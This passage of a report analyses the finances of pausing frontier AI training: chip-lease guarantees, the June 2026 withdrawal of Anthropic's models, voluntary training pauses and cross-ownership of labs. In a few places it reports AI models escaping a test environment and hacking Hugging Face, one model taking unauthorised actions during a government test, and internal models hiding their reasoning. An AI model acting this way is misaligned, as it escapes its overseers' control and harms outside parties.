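| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the chips are sold, the proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then pays what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to its maximum. Quartz (2026) also reported that Broadcom pays if Anthropic stops making lease payments and the chips sell for too little.

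Broadcom could therefore lose far less than $29 billion. Its exposure grows as the chips arrive, in about 16 batches, and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. But Cape Fear Advisors found no estimate in any filing of what the used chips would sell for, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $29 billion is at risk.

### Who loses when the lab stops paying

Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion, buys chips with it and leases them to a lab for five years. Leaving interest aside, the lab's rent repays $2 billion of the loan each year. The lab stops paying after one year, when the developer still owes the lender $8 billion. The developer sells the chips for $5 billion, half their original price, and has no other money to repay the remaining $3 billion.

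The table shows who bears that gap, in billions of dollars.

| | Lender loses | Guarantor loses | Lab pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lab can't pay, no guarantee | 3.0 | — | 0 |
| Lab can't pay, guarantee covers the whole loan | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Lab can't pay, guarantee excludes $1.3 billion of junior debt | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Lab can pay, no guarantee | 0 | — | 3.0 |
| Lab can pay, guarantee covers the whole loan | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

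The third row uses the proportions of Broadcom's deal. After a year, the senior lenders are owed $6.7 billion. They get $5 billion from the chips and $1.7 billion from the guarantor, and the junior lenders get nothing. In the last row, the guarantor pays the lender and then recovers the money from the lab.

The guarantee protects the lender, but a lab that can pay still owes the same $3 billion. The lab benefits only if the guarantor is more willing than the lender to wait for the money or forgive some of it, as a chip maker hoping to keep a customer might be.

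A guarantee could also ease the political pressure described earlier, because the losses would fall on a rich chip maker before they reached pension funds and insurers. Nvidia made a profit of $64.9 billion in its third quarter, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Even paying the full $105 billion would take less than two quarters of profit at that rate.

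The gap depends heavily on the chips' resale price. It would be zero if they sold for 80 percent of their original price and $5.5 billion if they sold for 25 percent. Nvidia has separately promised that certain leased chips will keep at least 25 percent of their original value, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Nvidia would pay nothing under that promise in the example, because the chips sell for half their original price.

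If several labs stopped paying at once, many used chips would come up for sale while few companies wanted them. The chip makers, as guarantors, would then owe more just as their sales of new chips fell. They can therefore absorb one lab's default much more easily than an industry-wide one.

### A stake in the lab's growth

Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so it would want them to grow even without any guarantees. Its data-centre sales were $89 billion in the quarter to late July. If OpenAI bought fewer chips, Nvidia could sell some of the remainder to OpenAI's rivals, particularly while chips were scarce. But a guarantee makes part of Nvidia's money depend on how OpenAI itself does. The Ohio guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, which gives Nvidia a further reason to want OpenAI's revenue to rise.

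As a guarantor, Nvidia mainly needs OpenAI to pay its bills, which OpenAI could do during a pause by serving customers with its existing models. But Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI and needs it to keep ordering them. A short pause by a lab with plenty of cash would therefore trouble Nvidia more as a seller than as a guarantor, though a pause that lasted for years could hurt it in both roles.

Guarantees also let labs make larger commitments. In the Ohio contract, the landlord agrees to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provides its guarantee. OpenAI might have found another backer or accepted a smaller site, but it would not have got this lease by itself.

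In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to that programme, including about $15.2 billion for five data-centre sites. A company called Fluidstack rents those buildings for Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. In return for its support at one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

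Anthropic could have borrowed some money without Broadcom's guarantee, since investors bought the $4.5 billion of B debt without one. But they charged more for that debt, and might not have lent the other $30 billion on the same terms.

On balance, these guarantees probably make a pause harder. They help the lab sign larger leases, which leaves it with more rent to pay and more idle chips if it later stops training. They relieve the lab only after it defaults, which a lab that hopes to resume work would try hard to avoid. A guarantee would help more if it let the lab postpone rent during a safety pause, but the published terms of these deals don't include that right.

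The chip makers plan to do much more of this. Broadcom and its financial partners designed their platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. Nvidia has announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital over time, though the parties have yet to sign final agreements.

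### How markets priced the risk

Investors can insure Nvidia's debt with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the company defaults. When the reports of the $250 billion guarantee appeared in July, the price of these swaps had its largest rise within a single day since active trading in them began the previous November, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Axios. Nvidia's shares also fell 4.5 percent that morning.

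Nvidia is worth about $5 trillion, so a fall of 4.5 percent is about $225 billion, nearly as much as the whole reported guarantee. Investors probably did not expect Nvidia to lose almost all of the guaranteed amount. They may also have been reacting to the chip-financing talks, or worrying that Nvidia needed to support its customers to keep selling chips.

It is easy to read too much into the jump in insurance costs, because it was a one-day change in a market about eight months old. In June, shortly before the news, Nvidia borrowed $4 billion for ten years at about 5 percent interest, so lenders evidently considered it a safe borrower then.

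In August, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, responded to the charge of circular financing by saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease," The State of AI reported. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This offers little reassurance about the Ohio project, because its first phase is still more than a year away.

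On Anthropic's chip debt, the B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders, whom Broadcom protects. On $24 billion of A2 debt, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's support is worth less than this, because the difference also reflects the A2 lenders being repaid first.

The same gap gives a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. Suppose the B lenders would lose everything if Anthropic defaulted, as the junior lenders do in the example, and the A2 lenders would lose nothing. The higher rate would then compensate the B lenders for a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year. If they expected to recover some of their money, the same rate would cover a higher risk. But lenders also want a reward for bearing risk, so they may have thought a default less likely. Their estimate would cover a default for any reason, so they must have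 thought a safety pause was unlikely to stop Anthropic from paying.

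## What happened when models were held back in 2026

No frontier lab has yet chosen to halt training for long, so the evidence on what holding back costs comes from shorter, milder episodes. In the largest, in June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to fewer customers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched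 both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

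### What the withdrawal cost

Anthropic is not known to have estimated its lost sales, but they were probably a small part of its revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* reported that Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year in May. At that rate, all its models would earn about $2.3 billion in 18 days. If the two withdrawn models would have earned a fifth of that, which is a guess, and no customer accepted a substitute, Anthropic lost about $460 million, or 4 percent of its second-quarter revenue.

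Some of that usage would have earned Anthropic nothing extra, because it had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no additional charge until 22 June. For the first ten days, it therefore mostly lost sales to businesses that pay by usage.

Revenue still grew about 144 percent in the quarter of the withdrawal, but growth slowed to 47 percent in the next (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The withdrawal probably doesn't explain much of the slowdown, because both models were back on sale on the first day of the third quarter. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth. Mowshowitz also points to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. Some customers may have switched to a competitor's model during the withdrawal and stayed, but the published totals can't show how many.

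Individual customers were affected immediately. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes its writer's software project stopping "in its tracks" because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at the task. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find any internal tools that called the two models and consider rerouting them. Anthropic later warned investors that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm," according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

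Investors hardly reacted. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reported that a contract tracking Anthropic's value before its listing fell 3.7 percent, but traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions. Anthropic had closed a $65 billion funding round in May, so it did not need to raise money during the withdrawal. Five months later it completed the largest initial public offering on record.

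No supplier is known to have cut off deliveries, declared a default or renegotiated a contract because of the withdrawal. A loss of a few hundred million dollars would barely affect a revenue target measured over 12 months, and Anthropic could keep taking delivery of chips.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, helped bring about the withdrawal. The order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report on the jailbreak, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). Amazon profits from Claude as a seller and as a shareholder, so its report is some evidence against the idea that suppliers always push a lab to sell more. But Amazon also sells competing models, and its motives aren't public. Whatever they were, Amazon influenced what Anthropic could sell, and it did so without using a vote or a contractual right.

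### How far June is a guide to a pause

The withdrawal is better evidence about the effects of lost sales than about those of a chosen pause in training. Anthropic could keep building its next model, although the ban on foreign employees using the two models may have slowed its research. It therefore did not fall behind its rivals as a lab that stopped training would.

Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few businesses depended on it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably cost much more.

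Customers and suppliers may also have been patient because the government was responsible and because they could expect Anthropic to restore the models as soon as it was allowed to. They might be less patient with a lab that paused voluntarily and gave no end date.

OpenAI's case was milder. It initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Existing customers lose nothing in a limited release, and the lab can still charge the first users. OpenAI doesn't publish quarterly accounts, so the effect on its revenue is unknown. A lab that refused such a request would risk an order like the one Anthropic received.

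### Pauses the labs chose

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. In November, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

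| Lab | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | High-risk training and testing of models that can run code or reach outside systems | Two weeks | Product work, most deployment and most research |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales of existing models |

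Anthropic's summer pause fits the earlier estimate that a short halt in training leaves sales and bills largely unchanged. In the quarter that included most or all of the pause, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose faster. But customers were buying models that Anthropic had already trained, so any damage from the pause would appear later, if a new model was delayed.

The two labs also stopped around the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other. Nolan described them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

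Outsiders had to rely on the labs to disclose these pauses. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing."

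The November delay is the closest of the three to a precautionary pause. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would cut the lead by nearly half.

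Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to work that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Reassigning staff is harder to fake than announcing a delay. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have set it back by much less than six weeks. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause.

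### Has Anthropic given up revenue and part of its lead?

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that at many points "we have given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial ..." to serve the company's mission. Several named cases support this claim, although most of the figures come from him or his company.

The best example of a lost lead dates from 2022, when Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT but held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Amodei says Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, and that the delay probably gained the world a few months, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Nobody can know whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. Anthropic has also said it preferred selling to businesses, so it may not have wanted the consumer market as much as OpenAI did.

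In the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that cutting off access in China cost Anthropic "several hundred million" in revenue, a significant fraction of its total at the time. The losses from Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude without limits are better documented because the refusal led to a court case. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and told the court that billions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk, though it had reason to give a high estimate because it was suing over the losses.

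Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws, including 271 new ones in the Firefox browser. Amodei said in an interview that a release would have helped commercially. Anthropic may not have given up much, because about 200 vetted organisations got access and its servers were reportedly already under strain. The interviewer also told Amodei that some people saw the decision as good marketing.

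Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. This safeguard is less well known, but it may cost more. Anthropic says it carries "real costs for us with customers," and Mowshowitz lists it among the possible reasons for the weak third quarter.

Amodei's claim is therefore reasonably well supported. But the best-documented losses are in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while a six-month halt in training could cost Anthropic billions. Its willingness to accept the smaller losses is only limited evidence that it would accept the larger one.

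### Models that stay inside the lab

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

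An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even when that was costly.

Staff have debated whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would be easier to square with supply contracts than halting training. The lab would keep training and using new models, so its research chips would stay in use. It would pay its suppliers from sales of older models and investors' money, and it could still order enough capacity to reach a milestone like Amazon's. But it would give up the new models' potential revenue, which would make a revenue target like Google's harder to reach as the older models aged.

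Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that if employees couldn't use its models, the company could serve "billions of dollars more revenue with that internal compute," according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. The company could earn that extra revenue only while customers are waiting for capacity. Rao also said that internal use is worthwhile because it speeds up research, so a lab that kept its best model to itself might develop its next one sooner.

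The contracts therefore give a worried lab a reason to keep its models internal rather than stop training them. Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes the lab's control, as happened when unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack.

### Could anyone stop the next training run?

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written in June while Anthropic's models were still switched off, argues that nobody is set up to stop the company's next training run. It considers five candidates for that role and rules out the government because the June order applied to finished models and was not based on any rule that Anthropic had accepted in advance.

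| Who might stop it | The essay's objection | What later evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Management, under its safety policy | Anthropic removed its duty to pause as its valuation rose | It has paused training since, by choice |
| Customers | They can reward only the safety decisions they can see | Anthropic now announces some training delays |
| Compute partners | Their contracts assume that growth continues | None is known to have a right to demand a pause |
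| The public, through index funds | Their votes don't reach decisions about training | The founders hold 50.1 percent of most votes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its new powers cover finished models | It elects most of the board |

The essay is right that compute partners are an unlikely source of restraint. But it describes Anthropic's balance sheet as having "no slack," whereas the prospectus published four months later showed more than enough cash for a short pause. The minimum payments make a pause less attractive but not impossible.

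The essay named three findings that would each prove it wrong. One was a charter that kept the Trust's majority on the board and expressly reserved the power to halt development. Anthropic's prospectus confirms the majority, but no express power to halt development is known. Another was a safety policy with triggers that outsiders could check. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind it.

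The remaining test was whether Anthropic would delay something material after its shares began trading, and tell shareholders why. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days after trading began. He gave his reasons in a public essay. If six weeks counts as material, Anthropic met the test, and the claim behind it fails by its own standard.

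But that standard was too easy to meet, because the essay had already accepted that Anthropic could pause. It objected that nobody could make the company pause. In November, management decided to delay the run and for how long. If it had started the run on schedule, the directors could have overruled it, but no supplier, customer or public shareholder is known to have had that power.

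## Investors that own stakes in several competing labs

Several suppliers own parts of more than one lab, which affects whether they would want a lab to pause. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and part of SpaceX, which owns xAI. If one lab pauses and its customers move to another, an investor in both recovers some of its losses.

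### Who owns what

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both stakes are probably slightly smaller now, because the offering closed the next day with an extra 147 million shares. If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would own 23.6 percent.

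In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. A year later, Nvidia committed another $10 billion in a private share sale, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Microsoft and four other companies bought a combined $6 billion of shares in that sale.

OpenAI's ownership is harder to establish. Microsoft held about 27 percent at the end of 2025, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2026). OpenAI then raised $122 billion, which reduced existing owners' percentage stakes. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes an unconfirmed share table that still lists Microsoft at 26.79 percent after that round, with Amazon at 4.66 percent and Nvidia at 3.47 percent. The technology writer Siegler put Microsoft closer to 23 percent.

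The lower figure is more plausible. The leaked table gives the OpenAI Foundation 25.8 percent, or about $220 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. But OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion," or roughly 21 percent. The table may therefore leave out some of the new shares, which would mean it overstates Microsoft's stake too. Siegler's estimate could be a little low, though, because it assumes Microsoft bought few or no shares in the round, and Verdict lists Microsoft among the buyers.

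Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At the $852 billion valuation, the first $15 billion bought about 1.8 percent of OpenAI, and the full sum would buy about 5.9 percent. If OpenAI paused before meeting either condition, it might have to wait longer for the remaining $35 billion.

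Google owned 6.11 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). SpaceX has since issued many shares to buy xAI and to list on the stock market, so Google's percentage is probably lower now.

| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 2%, or 6% if it invests everything it has promised | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all its notes | None known | Nova |
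| Google | None known | 13.4% | 6.1% at the end of 2025 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | About 23% to 27% | Up to $5 billion, plus part of a $6 billion purchase | None known | MAI |
| Nvidia | About 3.5% | Up to $20 billion | Probably a small stake, because it had invested in xAI | Nemotron, an open model family |
| **Investors' votes** | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Mostly none | Elon Musk holds 85.1% of the votes | |

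The table may miss some ties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they caution that such documents leave out private deals.

### Cross-ownership and common ownership

Google's stake in its competitor Anthropic is an example of cross-ownership. Nvidia has common ownership, because it holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft have both kinds, because each owns parts of two labs and also develops its own models.

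Google's stake in Anthropic slightly reduces what Google would lose by pausing. Suppose Google would lose 10 by pausing work on Gemini, and 6 of that would go to Anthropic. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so it would get back 0.8 and have a net loss of 9.2. In the test for keeping a promise, Google's V would fall by 8 percent. The stake doesn't reduce Anthropic's loss from pausing, because Anthropic doesn't share in Google's profits.

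Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out the antitrust theory in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (2000). The risk of losing customers to competitors usually discourages a company from raising its prices. But if the company's owner also owns part of a competitor, the owner recovers some of the loss through that stake and has less reason to want either company to compete hard. The same reasoning applies to a lab that loses customers because it has stopped improving its models.

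Suppose lab A pauses alone and loses 10. Lab B gains 6 of this, and the other 4 disappears because some customers wait or buy nothing. The same would be true in reverse if lab B paused alone. When A pauses, an investor that owns 14 percent of A and none of B loses 1.4. An investor that owns 14 percent of both labs also gains 0.84 on B, so its net loss is 0.56.

If both labs pause, nothing passes between them, and each loses only the 4 that disappears.

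| Investor's loss | Only A pauses | Both labs pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Owns 14% of A | 1.40 | 0.56 |
| Owns 14% of A and 14% of B | 0.56 | 1.12 |

An investor with a stake only in lab A would much prefer a joint pause to a pause by A alone, as would A itself. A shared owner loses twice as much in a joint pause as in a lone one, because it bears both labs' losses and recovers nothing. Shared owners may therefore tolerate one lab's pause better than a joint one. That could be a problem for conditional commitments, because a lab that promises to pause only if its rivals do is proposing a joint pause.

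The result depends on where the customers go. If a third lab kept working and took all the customers that A and B lost, A and B would each lose 10 and the shared owner would lose 2.8.

The example also leaves out D, the harm that a pause averts. An investor with holdings across the economy would suffer if AI caused a disaster, even if the lab responsible survived. An index fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might accept a joint pause for that reason, despite losing money on the labs.

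### What each investor would lose

The actual stakes are much less equal than those in the example. Suppose Anthropic loses 10 by pausing, of which OpenAI gains 4, Google's Gemini business gains 2, and 4 disappears. The table uses Amazon's and Google's November stakes in Anthropic. The assumed stakes for Microsoft and Nvidia, 2 percent and 4 percent, are rough estimates from the sums they agreed to invest. For OpenAI, the assumed stakes are 23 percent for Microsoft, 3.5 percent for Nvidia and 1.8 percent for Amazon.

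| Investor | Change on its Anthropic stake | Change on its OpenAI stake | Change on its own models | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | −1.46 | +0.07 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Google | −1.34 | 0 | +2.00 | +0.66 |
| Microsoft | −0.20 | +0.92 | 0 | +0.72 |
| Nvidia | −0.40 | +0.14 | 0 | −0.26 |

On these assumptions, Google and Microsoft would profit if only Anthropic paused. Amazon would lose almost as much as if it owned no part of OpenAI. Its estimated loss would be larger if the table included Amazon's notes, whose value rises and falls with Anthropic's shares.

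If OpenAI pauses instead and Anthropic gains the 4, the positions of Amazon and Microsoft reverse, with Microsoft losing about 2.2 and Amazon gaining about 0.4. Each has a large stake in one lab and a small stake in the other, so each would mostly want the lab it owns more of to continue. Only Nvidia holds similar percentages of both labs, as the theory usually assumes a shared owner does.

### Selling compute to both labs

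For some of these investors, sales to the labs matter at least as much as their shares in them. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $89 billion in a single quarter, compared with the roughly $50 billion it has agreed to invest in OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

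A supplier that sells to two competing labs may lose little when customers move between them. Suppose a cloud company sells 20 units of compute each to labs A and B. If A pauses, it would like to buy 5 fewer units, while B needs 3 more to serve A's former customers, so total demand falls by 2 units.

| The cloud company's sales | Neither lab pauses | Only A pauses | Both labs pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
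| Labs can cut their orders | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| Labs owe a minimum of 20 each | 40 | 43 | 40 |

With minimum payments, the cloud company sells *more* when one lab pauses, because A still pays for compute it doesn't need and B orders more. In both rows, the supplier earns more from a lone pause than from a joint one, so its sales give it the same incentive as a shared stake does.

Amazon and Microsoft rent computing capacity to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could still benefit as suppliers if customers moved from one lab to the other. Verdict reported that Amazon's investment in OpenAI came with an agreement that OpenAI would use two gigawatts of Amazon's capacity. Nvidia also supplies both labs. OpenAI has arranged to use five gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, two of them for training, and Anthropic also runs its models on Nvidia chips. Google isn't known to have a comparable contract with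 OpenAI, so it would benefit less as a supplier if Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI.

A supplier might view a longer pause differently. If A expected to pause for years, it would stop ordering new capacity, and B's extra orders might not make up for the lost sales.

### Whether a lab would take its owners' other stakes into account

An investor may want a lab to pause or carry on without being able to affect its decision. O'Brien and Salop therefore separate *financial interest*, an owner's share of the profits, from *corporate control*, its influence over what the company does. In their model, a lab's managers count each dollar earned by a competitor as worth *w* dollars of their own, where

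***w* = Σ(control of A × share of B) ÷ Σ(control of A × share of A)**

and each sum covers all of A's shareholders.

Suppose founders own 10 percent of lab A and none of lab B, while an investor owns 14 percent of each. If the founders have four-fifths of the control and the investor has one-fifth, then

*w* = (0.2 × 0.14) ÷ (0.2 × 0.14 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.26.

Lab A would then treat a pause that costs it 10 and brings Lab B 6 as if it cost only 8.4. If the investor had no control, *w* would be zero and Lab A would count the full 10.

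The second case is closer to Anthropic's, because its big suppliers' shares in the company have no votes "except as otherwise required by law," according to its November registration statement. Anthropic's founders aren't known to own any OpenAI shares. If votes were the only source of influence, Anthropic's leaders would ignore how a pause affected Amazon's or Nvidia's other investments.

### Evidence from airlines and cereal

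Researchers disagree about whether shared owners affect prices, even when those owners can vote. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu present the best-known evidence that they do in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They studied how fares on US airline routes changed with the overlap among the airlines' shareholders between 2001 and 2014, and estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 7 percent on the average route.

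Some other factor might both raise fares and attract the same investors to competing airlines. To address this, the researchers also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a competing asset manager. The merger increased ownership overlap on some routes more than others, for reasons that had little to do with conditions on any particular route. Fares rose more where the overlap increased more.

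Critics objected that the study's measure of common ownership combined shareholders' stakes with the airlines' market shares, which can change along with fares for many reasons. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the evidence in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022) and traced the link with fares to the market shares rather than to who owned the airlines. O'Brien, who had helped develop the theory, also co-wrote a 2017 paper that found no evidence of higher fares.

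Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson avoided that measure in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2021). They used detailed supermarket sales data to compare two models of how cereal manufacturers set prices. In one, each manufacturer maximised its own profit. In the other, it also counted its competitors' profits to the extent that its shareholders owned those competitors. The second model implied large effects on prices, but the first fitted the data better.

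In another paper, the same three economists calculated *w* for large US companies. If managers behaved as the theory supposes, the average company would have valued a dollar of another company's profit at about 20 cents in 1980 and 70 cents in 2017. It would be surprising if managers cared that much about their competitors' profits, and the cereal result suggests that many don't, perhaps because shareholders rarely discuss individual prices with them.

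These studies mostly concern large asset managers, which own small percentages of many companies. The AI investors are fewer, know the business well and deal with the labs all the time, so they might more easily tell the labs what they want. But Amazon and Google can't vote their shares in Anthropic, whereas asset managers can usually vote theirs.

### From prices to the speed of research

Findings on how shared owners affect prices are a weak guide to whether those owners would slow down research. A company can reverse a price increase within days, but a lab that stops training may still be behind a year later. Research can hurt a competitor, but it can also help one, because ideas spread.

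In *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019), Ángel López and Xavier Vives modelled how shared ownership of competing firms affects their research. In their model, firms do research to cut their costs, and some of the benefit leaks to competitors. When a lot leaks, shared ownership increases research, because one firm's discovery also helps the investor's other firm. When little leaks, shared ownership reduces research, because the discovery mainly takes sales from that other firm. At levels of leakage in between, shared ownership leads firms to do more research but sell less.

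Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and colleagues found in *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* that common ownership of US companies was associated with more innovation when the companies used similar technology, and with less when they sold similar products. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar technology and sell similar products, so this finding doesn't clearly predict whether their shared owners would want faster or slower research.

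The theory is more helpful for particular kinds of research. A lab that publishes a way to make models safer helps its competitors and takes few customers from them. An investor with stakes in several labs should therefore want more safety research than an investor in only one, and less work on features that only move customers from one of those labs to another. If a lab used its freed chips for safety research during a pause and shared the results, such an investor would get something in return for the lost sales.

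The closest evidence comes from drug development. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), by Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor, examines venture capital firms that backed competing drug start-ups. These investors tended to hold back projects at the lagging start-up, withhold money from it, or steer its research elsewhere, which saved them from paying twice for similar work.

If AI investors behaved the same way, they would want the weaker lab to slow down and the leader to continue. A pause by the weaker lab would prevent less harm than a pause by the leader, which makes the most capable models. The comparison with venture capital may also overstate the investors' power. Venture capital firms often sit on a start-up's board, and a young company may have no other source of money, whereas Anthropic has plenty of cash and its suppliers can't elect its directors.

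### What regulators have found

The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report in January 2025 on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant revenue-sharing rights and some exclusive rights, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. They also found that the labs had agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, and that the investors had some rights to be consulted or to exercise control.

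The staff listed possible dangers, among them that other developers might struggle to get compute and labs might find it expensive to change suppliers. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the report but rejected this section as speculation from a quick study of three partnerships. They still wanted the agency to make sure that large technology companies didn't control AI developers to weaken competition.

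Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships to see whether they counted as mergers. One of its tests is *material influence*, the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: outside merger rules | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
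| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: outside merger rules | Google had not gained material influence |
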